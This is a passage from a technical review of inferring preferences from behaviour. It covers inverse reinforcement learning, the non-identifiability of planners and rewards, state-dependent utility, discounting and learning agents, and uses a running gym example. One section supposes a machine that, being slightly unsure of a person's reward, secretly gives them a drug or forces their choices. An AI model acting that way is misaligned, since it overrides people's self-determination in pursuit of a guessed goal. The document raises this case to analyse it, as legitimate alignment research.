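| Chance of walking, gym open | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chance of leaving the gym, per period | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Chance of walking if it leads to the sofa | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The second analyst's model fits the data perfectly but gives the wrong forecast. More data from the same environment would only make the analyst more certain of the wrong rewards.

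Kang calls the anchor assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The two descriptions are compatible. An anchor doesn't restrict which policies the model can fit, because for any policy and any choice of anchor rewards, some reward function with those anchor rewards produces that policy. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the anchor is right. But the anchor matters when someone uses the rewards to predict behaviour in a new environment.

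### Classification, then regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) turns this reasoning into a general method called GenPQR. The user can fix either the reward of one action in each state or a weighted average of the rewards of several actions. Let μ be the weights on the actions and g(s) the average reward the user assumes for state s.

The first step is to train an ordinary classifier to predict the agent's action from the state, which gives an estimate of log π(a|s). The second step is to solve

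W(s, a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + β E[W(s′, a′)]

where a′ is an action drawn with the weights μ. The method can do this by repeated regression. It starts with W = 0, computes the right-hand side for each recorded transition, fits a function to the results, and uses that function as the next W. Finally, it recovers the reward by subtracting the weighted average of W in each state and adding g:

r(s, a) = W(s, a) − Σ μ(a′|s) W(s, a′) + g(s)

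Given the transitions and the discount factor, a reward estimated this way from a single environment simply restates the policy and the normalisation g in a different form. The agent's preferences affect the estimate only through the policy, and g determines whatever the policy leaves open.

In simulations, GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method that learns its value function only from occasions when the agent takes the anchor action. With 200 recorded trajectories and a rare anchor action, the mean squared error was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common anchor action, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. Both methods used the correct anchor reward, so the errors measure how well they estimate the reward after the user has resolved the ambiguity correctly.

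A further experiment replaced the assumed normalisation with data. Besides the usual record of actions, the researchers used a separate sample that recorded states and noisy rewards but not actions. They used the average reward in each state as g. With 5,000 trajectories in this extra sample, the error fell to 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor action. In medicine, hospital records of patients' outcomes under standard care might provide such a sample, but only if the recorded outcomes measure the reward in question.

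### Forecasts that need no unique reward

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) found that some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the observed behaviour, so those predictions need no normalisation. Rawat and Rust see room for optimism in this, but also for caution, because other predictions about behaviour and welfare can depend heavily on the normalisation.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that all fitting rewards give the same difference in value between two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. Shaping changes every policy's total value by the same amount, which cancels when two policies are compared. Both analysts in the gym example would agree that walking and then always training is worth 1 more than resting. The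 true rewards give −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, and the wrongly anchored ones give −2 + 0.5 × 6 = 1. Even the log-policy reward gives the right difference, and Van der Laan and colleagues use it to estimate such differences with valid confidence intervals.

All fitting rewards also predict the same new policy after the agent loses some of its options, provided the remaining actions still lead where they used to. Whether the two analysts agree therefore depends on how the gym closes. Suppose the person can still walk there but finds the equipment gone and has to leave. The closure has then removed only the option of training. Walking is worth −1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −2 under the true rewards and −2 + 0.5 × 0 = −2 under the wrongly anchored ones. Both analysts correctly predict that the person will walk 12% of the time.

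If walking instead leads straight to the sofa, the person avoids the embarrassment of leaving the gym, and the correct forecast is 27%. The second analyst still predicts 12%, because with the wrong anchor they counted that embarrassment as part of the reward for walking.

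## What is lost when the planner is unknown

The two analysts in the gym example agreed about how the person plans but disagreed about the reward for leaving. Observers of real people rarely know how those people plan. People forget things, overrate their chances and neglect the future, so anyone trying to learn what they want has to infer the planner and the reward function together.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; conference version 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann asked how much behaviour can reveal about a person's planner and utility function. They assumed that the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy, including what the person would do in states that never come up. Watching for longer would add nothing, because the observer can already predict every action.

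The policies in the analysis are deterministic, so the gym example below uses the person's most likely actions, walking when the gym is open and resting when it is closed. The state includes whether the gym is open, so a single policy covers both cases.

### Any reward fits any policy

For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. The person in the example might love the gym, hate it or care only about stamps. A planner that always returns "walk if it is open, rest if it is closed" produces the same policy in all three cases.

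Bayesian statistics does not solve this problem. To calculate the probability of the behaviour under a given reward function, an observer has to average over planners, weighting each by its prior probability. The observer cannot learn all of these weights from behaviour, because behaviour never changes the relative odds of two planner-reward pairs that predict the same actions. An observer who initially thinks one such pair is nine times as likely as another will still think so after watching a million evenings of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that descriptions of what is the case do not, without further assumptions, imply what ought to be.

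They consider this ambiguity worse than the earlier ones. Observing a perfect planner in enough environments removes the earlier ambiguities that matter, but an ambiguity that arises because the planner may be irrational can remain however many environments are observed.

A machine that has to act for a person without knowing their reward function can also do badly. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Take the reward function under which the best and worst policies are furthest apart in value. If the machine's policy is closer in value to the worst, its regret is at least half the gap. If it is closer to the best, negating all the rewards makes the best policy the worst and the worst the best, so the machine's regret is again at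 least half the gap.

In the gym example, let rewards range from −2 to 2. In the most extreme case, resting and the sofa give 2 per period while walking and the gym give −2. Resting is then worth 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 and walking is worth −4, a gap of 8. A machine that always chooses walking therefore has a regret of 8, as does one that always chooses resting when the rewards are negated. Tossing a coin limits the regret to 4 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee less.

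This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show that it is likely. An observer may reasonably think that almost nobody wants the opposite of what they appear to want, but has to base that opinion on something other than the policy.

### Three degenerate pairs and a reversal

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three planner-reward pairs that fit any policy. They call these pairs degenerate.

The indifferent planner always returns the observed policy. Combined with a reward of zero for everything, it describes a person who acts out of habit and wants nothing. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It fits any policy if the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else. Cao and colleagues mention this degenerate reward. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. With a reward of −1 for whatever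 the person does and 0 for anything else, it describes someone who dislikes all their own actions and picks them for that reason.

There is also a way to reverse any planner-reward pair. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that negates the reward function it receives and then does what p would do. If −p receives the reward function −R, the two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) therefore produce the same policy from opposite desires. The reverse of a perfect planner is a contrary planner, which picks the option with the lowest total reward. In the gym example, the reversed rewards are +1 for walking and −2 per period at the gym. Walking to the open gym is then worth 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1 and resting is worth 0, so the contrary planner walks.

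All five pairs in the table predict that the person will walk when the gym is open and rest when it is closed. The last two columns show what a machine would choose for the person if it maximised the reward function in that row.

| Planner | Reward function | Machine's choice, gym open | Machine's choice, gym closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −1 for walking, 2 per period at the gym | Walk | Rest |
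| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Either | Either |
| Greedy | 1 for the usual action | Walk | Rest |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for the usual action | Rest | Walk |
| Contrary | +1 for walking, −2 per period at the gym | Rest | Walk |

A machine that acted on the bottom row would keep the person at home while the gym was open and send them out after it closed.

In the earlier example, observing the person after the gym closed singled out one reward function from five because the observer knew the planner. If the planner is unknown, such observations cannot distinguish a planner that picks the best option from one that picks the worst option under negated rewards. Negating every reward negates the value of every option, so both planners make the same choice. This remains true if the person becomes more patient, faces a deadline or moves to another city. It also holds when choices are random. With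 negated rewards, a planner that chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of minus its value would walk 73% of the time when the gym is open and 27% when it is closed, exactly like the original person.

The reversed pair is in one respect harder to dismiss than the degenerate ones, because it makes the same predictions as the original pair in every environment, including those nobody has observed. An observer can't use the greedy pair to predict behaviour in an unfamiliar environment, since its reward function depends on already knowing what the person does there.

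### Why short programs do not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, isn't enough to identify the right planner-reward pair among those that fit the behaviour. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which published the paper, considered this the important contribution and thought the regret theorem added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues.

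The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. It seems at first to favour sensible explanations. Suppose a driver always takes the fastest route through a city with a million junctions. A program that finds the fastest route could be far shorter than a table of every turn.

But the program for the indifferent pair can compute the fastest route instead of using the table. It then treats that route as the driver's fixed habit and sets the reward to zero. This makes it the same as the program for the sensible explanation, with a line or two added.

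The same construction works for any policy. It starts with the shortest program for any planner-reward pair that fits. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, which can then be used to build the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair. Each takes only a few more instructions than the original program. Reversing the original pair takes even fewer, since it only adds minus signs.

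The number of extra instructions depends on the programming language. The four conversions just described turn any pair into one of the three degenerate pairs or into its reverse. A language is "c-reasonable" if none of these conversions can lengthen the shortest program for a pair by more than c bits. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c seems intuitively small enough.

They then prove that, for any c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair that fits the policy, and the complexity of every pair is within c bits of that of its reverse. If the simplest pair took 1,000,000 bits and c were 200, no degenerate pair would take more than 1,000,200.

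Whether 200 bits is a small difference depends on how the observer uses simplicity. In the usual Bayesian version, each extra bit halves the prior probability, so an explanation that is 200 bits longer has a prior 2^200 times smaller. The NIPS reviewer raised a similar problem with the submitted draft. The draft set no upper limit on its constant, and the reviewer pointed out that the number of equally simple pairs could grow exponentially with that constant. The published paper has a reworked argument but still gives no figure for c.

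The result about degenerate pairs therefore matters only if the sensible pair is well above the minimum complexity. The result about reversed pairs depends less on this. A pair and its reverse may differ in length by a few bits, but the shorter one is not necessarily right. A programmer can describe the same driver as maximising a reward or minimising its negative, and which description is shorter may depend on the programming language.

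### Is the sensible explanation really more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. By a "reasonable" pair they mean one that agrees with human judgements about what people want and when they are being irrational. They have no formal definition, and note that one would probably solve the original problem. Their case for the conjecture is mostly qualitative.

A reasonable planner is complex partly because human biases are so detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A reasonable planner would have to specify how strong this effect is, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person. Any planner-reward pair determines how much the person loses through mistakes in each state. For a reasonable pair, these losses form a huge, irregular list.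 The indifferent and greedy pairs imply no losses, and the anti-greedy pair implies a loss of 1 at every step.

This shows that a reasonable pair is complex, but so is human behaviour. The policy already includes what the person would pay for chocolate after thinking of each number. For the conjecture to hold, separating desires from mistakes must also take a lot of information that the policy does not contain.

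How people separate desires from mistakes seems to depend on who is judging and how the question is put to them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite work from 1974 on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people's preferences conflict with expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can affect how people describe their own values.

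The remaining argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without success. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this failure as an indication, rather than a proof, that no simple method exists, which seems right because the evidence is weak.

The conjecture could be false. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour contains one part that represents what they want and another that plans. The sensible pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer programs built around it. The paper does not rule this out. The shortest program may instead have dozens of interacting parts, in which case someone would have to decide which of them to call desires. The NIPS reviewer at first found the assumption about complexity unjustified, but was convinced by the authors' response.

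Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair remains almost as simple as the sensible one.

### Does the argument prove too much?

A similar argument seems to apply to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and absurd combinations could explain the same events. For example, the initial conditions could list everything that ever happens, which would make the laws unnecessary. Physicists nevertheless use Occam's razor successfully.

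In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish this theory from general relativity, but that hardly matters, because both make the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also agree on every prediction, but a machine that acts on one may do the opposite of a machine that acts on the other.

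A comment on the essay gives a more realistic case. A machine might infer that a coffee drinker doesn't want coffee and drinks it only because of some limitation or mistake. It might also infer that people who avoid heroin do want it, because they would act as if they wanted it once they had tried it, and that avoiding it is the mistake. Each conclusion can fit all of the person's behaviour if the machine assumes a suitable kind of irrationality.

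Physicists can also run many experiments with different starting conditions and the same laws, but nobody can give a person a new reward function and watch the same planner work on it. Researchers can do this with simulated agents, which Shah and colleagues used to try to learn planners from examples.

### Other ways to measure simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct planner-reward pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Occam's razor would then give the right answer, but only because the designer already knew it. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Still, the four conversions need only basic operations, such as negation and finding the largest number in a list, which ordinary languages can express briefly.

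Another option is to count running time as well as length. This seems to penalise the greedy pair, because its planner has to run the whole policy again to check the reward for each action. It doesn't penalise the indifferent pair, whose planner doesn't use the reward function and so takes about as long as the policy itself. The greedy pair can also avoid the penalty if its planner can read the reward function's code, because it can then find the policy in that code and run it once.

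Limiting the complexity of only the reward function would still allow the indifferent pair, which has the simplest possible reward function, and limiting only the planner would still allow the greedy pair, which has an extremely simple planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still treat the person as acting from habit in half of all states and as greedy in the other half. That pair divides the complexity between planner and reward function but is no more informative about what the person wants.

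### An accurate model includes the mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already argued that unlimited data would not solve the problem. In his "easy goal inference problem", the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The problem is easy only in that it removes the practical obstacles, and Christiano considered it wide open.

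Christiano argues that accuracy, the standard by which researchers normally judge a model of behaviour, is not enough if a machine is to do better than the person being modelled. A machine that follows a perfectly accurate model of the student from the first section will miss the same deadlines. To do better, it needs a model of the student's errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair", to separate the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should discard.

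The machine can't use predictive accuracy to choose an error model. An indifferent student and an overconfident one both miss the deadline, so the two explanations fit a record of missed deadlines equally well.

Christiano thinks the usual error models, which add random noise to good planning, are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational, but not for designing a city or running a company. He doubts that describing all the ways people fall short of their goals would be easier than describing human behaviour in full. Asking what the brain is optimised for may not help either, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success.

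A machine cannot learn the biases and the rewards at the same time "without more assumptions", according to Rohin Shah's summary in an introduction to an essay by Armstrong.

Another NIPS reviewer was less worried because existing methods, though not guaranteed to find the true reward function, still perform about as well as the person they learn from. This is a fair point about imitation, since even the greedy pair gives a machine the harmless goal of doing exactly what the person does. It doesn't hold when the machine is supposed to improve on the person.

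### When a machine overrides the person

A machine that departs from someone's usual behaviour might be correcting a mistake or imposing a goal the person doesn't have. The planner-reward framework can describe both cases, but the person's behaviour alone doesn't show which has happened.

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier essay by Armstrong, describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses another button instead. Pressing the switch again returns the agent to the first button. The agent might want to press whichever button the switch indicates. Or it might want only the first button, and the switch interferes with its ability to get what it wants. Manipulative advertising raises the same question when a company shows people such adverts, sees them buy the product and concludes that they really like it.

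Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a little uncertainty about a person's reward function can give a machine a reason to interfere. Suppose a machine could give the person in the gym example a drug that makes the walk delightful. It assigns a 99% probability to the original reward function and 1% to one that counts the drugged person's delight, so that walking under the drug gives 2 instead of −1.

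The person walks to the gym with or without the drug. Without it, the outcome is worth 1 under both hypotheses. With it, the outcome is still worth 1 if the original reward function is right, but 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 if the other reward function is right. The expected value with the drug is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.03, which is more than 1, so the machine gives them the drug.

If the person's rests are mistakes, the machine has a further reason to take over, because forcing the person to walk every time would raise their average payoff. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework does not yet capture ideas like mental integrity and self-determination, which would count against taking over.

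### The assumptions people share

People constantly infer each other's desires, and their conclusions often agree. Someone who sees a man running after a departing bus concludes that he wanted to catch it, not that he wanted to miss it and planned well. If we can't tell desires from mistakes by observing behaviour, it is hard to see how anyone does this.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. These may concern which reward functions are likely, or what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Economists make one when they assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption.

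People may learn these assumptions from observation. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that people learn what counts as rational from the community around them. A child hears adults call some actions silly and others sensible, and gradually starts to make the same judgements. A machine could presumably learn to predict those judgements too.

This would explain where the assumptions come from, but it wouldn't remove the need for them. Calling an action silly is also behaviour, and an observer who knows nothing about planners could explain the remark as a habit, a joke or a lie. To use it as evidence about what someone wants, the observer has to make a mild and plausible normative assumption, that people's remarks about mistakes are at least roughly reliable.

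*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* also uses Occam's razor against the idea of a utility function, because theories of rational choice need both a mechanism that maximises utility and a separately specified utility function for each context. The paper proposes that people instead complete patterns learned from their society, and that their "preferences" are inferences they construct along the way. This is close to the indifferent planner with a reward of zero, so a pair that looked like a mathematical trick resembles a serious theory of human behaviour.

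If that theory is correct, there may be no separate reward function to recover. But someone who wants to help a person still has to decide what would count as helping. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong distinguishes two reasons for attributing preferences to people: to predict what they will do, and to find out what they want in order to satisfy it. A theory without preferences might be excellent for predicting what people will do but useless for finding out what they want.

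Even a weak assumption about the planner can exclude the reversed pair. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to act well. The observer assumes only that it is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that its average loss compared with the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero as it gains experience. Such an agent can't keep choosing the worst option forever, which rules out the contrary planner. But under this assumption the observer can, in general, learn only the agent's preferred action in each state. In the gym example, the observer would learn that walking is better when the gym is open and resting is better when it is closed, but not by how much.

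Learning how much better one option is than another for an agent requires assumptions about how the agent behaves when it chooses the worse one. Boltzmann-rationality is one such assumption, but the paper points out that it fits real people poorly, because an agent would need perfect estimates of its options' values to make mistakes in exactly the proportions it predicts.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside the agent as well. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob. Only one pair of cards would let him beat her, but he has been betting confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and think, given the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and calling is rational in both cases.

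If Alice were a program, its code might settle the matter. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below 50%. The code would help only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represented that chance, and a human brain has no labels. Watching Alice play a hand after she had seen Bob's cards would also help, as long as the observer could assume that she believed what she saw.

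## How beliefs and foresight can stand in for desires

Alice was rational under both readings of her call. Her desires were unclear only because her beliefs were unclear, so an observer who knows that an agent plans well can still fail to work out what it wants.

Suppose the person in the gym example sets out believing that the gym is open with probability q. If it is closed, they end up on the sofa, which is worth 0. Let G be the value of arriving at an open gym. Walking is then worth −1 + 0.5 × q × G. The person walks 73% of the time, so walking must be worth 1, which means that q × G = 4. Someone who is certain the gym is open and for whom G is 4 will therefore behave the same way as someone who gives it even odds and for whom G is 8.

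| Belief that the gym is open (q) | Value of an open gym (G) | Chance of walking, usual day | Chance of walking, known to be closed | Chance of walking, known to be open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.999 |

Earlier, the observer could work out what the gym was worth to the person by watching them after it closed, because the observer knew what the person believed on the other days. Here the observer learns from the closure only how much the person dislikes the walk, and every row of the table still fits. The rows predict different behaviour if the gym starts to post its opening hours. The difference between them also matters to a machine deciding whether to buy the person a membership that costs the equivalent of 6 units of reward, which is worth buying if the person values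 the gym at 8 but not if they value it at 4.

### Bets and state-dependent utility

Decision theorists met this problem when studying single choices. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) describes a person choosing between acts. Each act's outcome depends on the "state of the world", meaning how the things the person is unsure about turn out. Savage, a statistician, proved that if the person's choices satisfy certain consistency axioms, they choose as if maximising expected utility, with a single set of probabilities and a utility function unique up to scale and an added constant. Choices alone therefore seem to reveal both what the person believes and what they want.

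The method infers a person's beliefs from their bets. If they would rather have £10 if the gym is open than £10 if it is closed, they presumably think it is more likely to be open. But £10 may also be worth more to them when the gym is open, because it buys a day pass. If it is worth 2 units of utility when the gym is open and 1 when it is closed, someone who thinks the odds are even will value the bet on "open" at 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the bet on "closed" at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Someone who values £10 at 1.5 either way, and thinks the gym has a two-thirds chance of being open, will arrive at the same two values.

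A utility function is state-dependent if the same outcome is worth different amounts in different states of the world. Savage's axioms exclude some cases of this, because they require a person to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, but they allow every outcome to be worth more in one state by the same factor. Suppose every prize is worth exactly twice as much to someone when the gym is open. They still prefer £10 to £5, and £5 to nothing, whether the gym is open or closed, and their choices satisfy all the axioms. But if they believe the probability that the gym is open is one-half, Savage's method will put their belief at two-thirds. The probabilities are unique only if we also assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state, and choices between bets can't test that assumption.

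Without the assumption, almost any beliefs will fit. Expected utility is a sum over states, and each term is the probability of a state, p(s), times the utility of the outcome there, u(x, s). Take any other probabilities p′(s) that are above zero wherever p(s) is, and replace the utility function with

u′(x, s) = u(x, s) × p(s) / p′(s)

Each product stays the same, and so does every choice. The choices don't even show which states the person considers impossible, because someone who doesn't care what happens in a state will bet just like someone who thinks that state can't occur.

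The economist Robert Aumann raised the difficulty in a letter to Savage in 1971. He described a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. Money would mean little to him if she died, so he might bet on her survival even if he thought her death just as likely. Savage conceded that the difficulty was serious, but thought the theory could still work if people were willing to consider odd combinations of outcomes and states, such as being hanged without any damage to their health.

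One way to separate beliefs from desires is to replace the person's own odds with stated ones. Suppose the gym's owner announces that a coin toss will decide whether it opens. If the person still prefers to bet on "open", then £10 must be worth more to them when the gym is open. This works only if they believe that the coin is fair and that the owner will abide by the result.

### Assuming that beliefs are accurate

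Economists usually deal with the problem by assuming rational expectations, which means that the agent's beliefs match the actual transition probabilities. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, the observer had 30 numbers from which to infer 40 rewards. An observer who doesn't know the agent's beliefs or patience must also infer 360 transition probabilities and a discount factor. Under rational expectations, the observer can estimate the transition probabilities from a record of what followed each action, so only the rewards and the discount factor remain to be inferred.

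If the gym was open on every day in the record, the observer will set q to 1 and conclude that the gym is worth 4. But if the person doubted that it would be open, the correct value may be 8. Whenever people underrate their chances, the observer mistakes their doubt for a weaker desire. A government that studied a little-known benefit in this way would conclude that few people wanted it. Inattention can have the same effect.

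### What tennis players believe

In some settings the reward is clear enough that a researcher can assume it and infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust point to professional tennis, where it is reasonable to give the server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studied whether servers aimed at the receiver's left, right or body. The beliefs to infer are the server's estimates of how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the rally if it does.

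Even with the reward known, Anderson and colleagues also had to model the chances of success. These may depend on the score and on the direction of earlier serves, and an unrestricted model would have needed 4,536 parameters for each pair of players. They used 44, of which 32 described the chances of success.

If the servers were mixing directions as game theory recommends, every direction would give the same chance of winning the game, but for most of the leading pairs the chances differed. The best serving strategy would have raised Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% if Djokovic had not changed his play, though in practice the receiver would notice and adapt. Such large gains are possible because small advantages on each point add up over a game. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games.

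The servers might have missed these gains because they planned badly or because they misjudged their chances. To find out which, Anderson and colleagues fitted models in which the server tries to win the current serve, the current point or the whole game. They concluded that false beliefs were the main cause. With accurate beliefs, a server who thought only about the current point would have done almost as well as one who planned the whole game.

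However, the inferred beliefs depend on how much foresight the model assumes. Andy Murray won 72% of his service games against Djokovic. His choice of serves fits beliefs that imply the same figure if he was planning point by point, but only 58% if he was planning whole games. Anderson and colleagues reject the whole-game model for nearly all the players, partly because it implies they were so pessimistic. This is reasonable, but it relies on a mild form of rational expectations. The estimated beliefs had to fit the results of the points as well as the choice of serves, so the method favours whichever level of foresight lets the beliefs stay closer to the truth.

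It also assumes that servers want only to win. If a player avoids certain serves to spare a sore shoulder, the model will represent this as a false belief about where serves succeed. A reviewer raised the related concern that players have private information about their health and stamina. Anderson and colleagues replied that strategies using only public information would still have won more games on average. That supports their finding that servers could win more often, but it doesn't rule out that a server wants something besides winning.

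### When an evaluator is mistaken

The same confusion can arise when people rate behaviour instead of acting themselves. In one early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand looked as if it was holding the ball. A learner that assumed the raters had seen the scene correctly would infer that they wanted the hand in front of the ball.

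Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback as a response to what the evaluator believed had happened. In their model, an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether the hand lifted the ball. Each feature contributes the strength of the evaluator's belief that it is present, multiplied by how much they like it, and the rating is the sum of these contributions. If the observer knows the beliefs, each rating gives a linear equation whose unknowns are how much the evaluator likes each feature.

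Suppose the features are "touched" and "lifted". An evaluator rates a video 5 if they believe the hand did both, and 0 if they believe it did neither. From these ratings, the observer can infer only that the values the evaluator places on touching and lifting add up to 5. The evaluator believes that in a third video the hand touched the ball without lifting it, and rates it 1, so lifting must be worth 4. The inference holds even if the evaluator is wrong about all three videos, provided the observer knows what they believed. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs are varied enough that their linear combinations cover every combination of features that can occur.

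The difficulty then becomes finding out what the evaluator believes, and Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic to model those beliefs exactly. They show that a more flexible model can replace the true one if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true one allows and also meets the condition on variety. They tentatively propose building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but do not test this.

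### Patience and self-control

Differences in patience can produce the same behaviour as differences in desire, and so can differences in confidence. In the earlier gym example, an impatient person who loves the gym may walk there exactly as often as a patient person who mildly likes it, although a deadline can help to tell them apart. Rawat and Rust also cite a proof by Abbring and Daljord (2020) that the discount factor is identifiable under rational expectations, given certain restrictions on the reward.

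These methods assume exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its weight with each step of delay. Experiments suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with a reward t steps away weighted by 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. The weight drops quickly at first and then more slowly, so people can change their minds as a reward approaches.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example of hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, where a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. After buying, exercise is immediate and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1,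 so going home is better, a kind of reversal that only exponential discounting rules out.

What the person does depends on how they handle the conflict. A "resolute" person buys the membership and exercises, because they stick to their original plan. A "naïve" person buys it, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A "sophisticated" person foresees this and never buys it. The same rewards and discounting can therefore lead to three different behaviours, and there is no agreed answer about which serves the person best.

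Even an observer who knows that the person is naïve, and knows their discount function, can't recover the reward. A second person might get +1 from buying the membership, −1 from exercising and nothing from the benefits. If they are also a naïve planner, buying is again worth 1 and exercising −1, so they behave exactly like the first person, and make mistakes equally often if both are Boltzmann-rational. Yet the first person wants to be fit and fails to follow through, while the second likes owning a membership and has no wish to exercise.

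A machine built to help might calculate what the person would choose if they discounted exponentially, with a factor of 0.9. For the person who wants to be fit, exercising would be worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11, and the machine should get them to the gym. For the other person, it would still be worth −1, and the machine should leave them alone.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. For Boltzmann-rational versions of the naïve and sophisticated planners, behaviour determines the reward function except for one free number per state, as in ordinary potential shaping, although no simple formula gives the resulting rewards. They then consider using the inferred reward with a discount function that weights rewards one step away differently. In almost any environment that eventually ends, for every reward function there is another that fits the observed behaviour equally well but leads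 to different behaviour under the new discount function.

The theorem doesn't show that the rival explanation is plausible, and few people buy gym memberships for the pleasure of buying them. It also applies only to behaviour in a single environment. Offering the person a membership to a permanently closed gym could distinguish the two explanations, because only someone who liked owning a membership would be tempted to buy it.

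### People who are still learning

Beliefs also change with experience. Someone who starts out thinking the gym is as likely to be open as closed, but finds it open on every visit, should come to expect it to be open, and their walking rate should rise from 73% to 95%. An observer who assumes the person's beliefs are accurate throughout will infer a value of 4 from the early weeks and 8 from the later ones.

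*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* analyses people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can choose well on the viewer's behalf by recommending whatever they chose last. For repeated choices from the same options, with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than the limit on the viewer's total regret. But, as the previous section noted, this doesn't reveal how much better one option is than another.

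The observer can learn those amounts if the viewer is Boltzmann-rational with respect to estimates that converge to the true rewards. The observer counts how often the viewer has chosen each genre and takes logarithms, as with the walking rates in the gym example. Early mistakes distort the count, but later choices gradually outweigh them. The observer has to know the temperature, and also the sum of the rewards to fix the added constant.

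This approach requires beliefs to be accurate eventually rather than from the start. This weaker assumption can still fail, because someone who is sure the gym is closed may never walk there and find out that it's open.

### Predicting an agent in new conditions

Knowing what an agent wants doesn't guarantee that an observer can predict what the agent will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how an AI system will behave outside the environment where it was trained. The system maximises expected utility according to its own causal model, meaning its beliefs about what affects what, and it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. The observer sees the system's decisions and the resulting utility.

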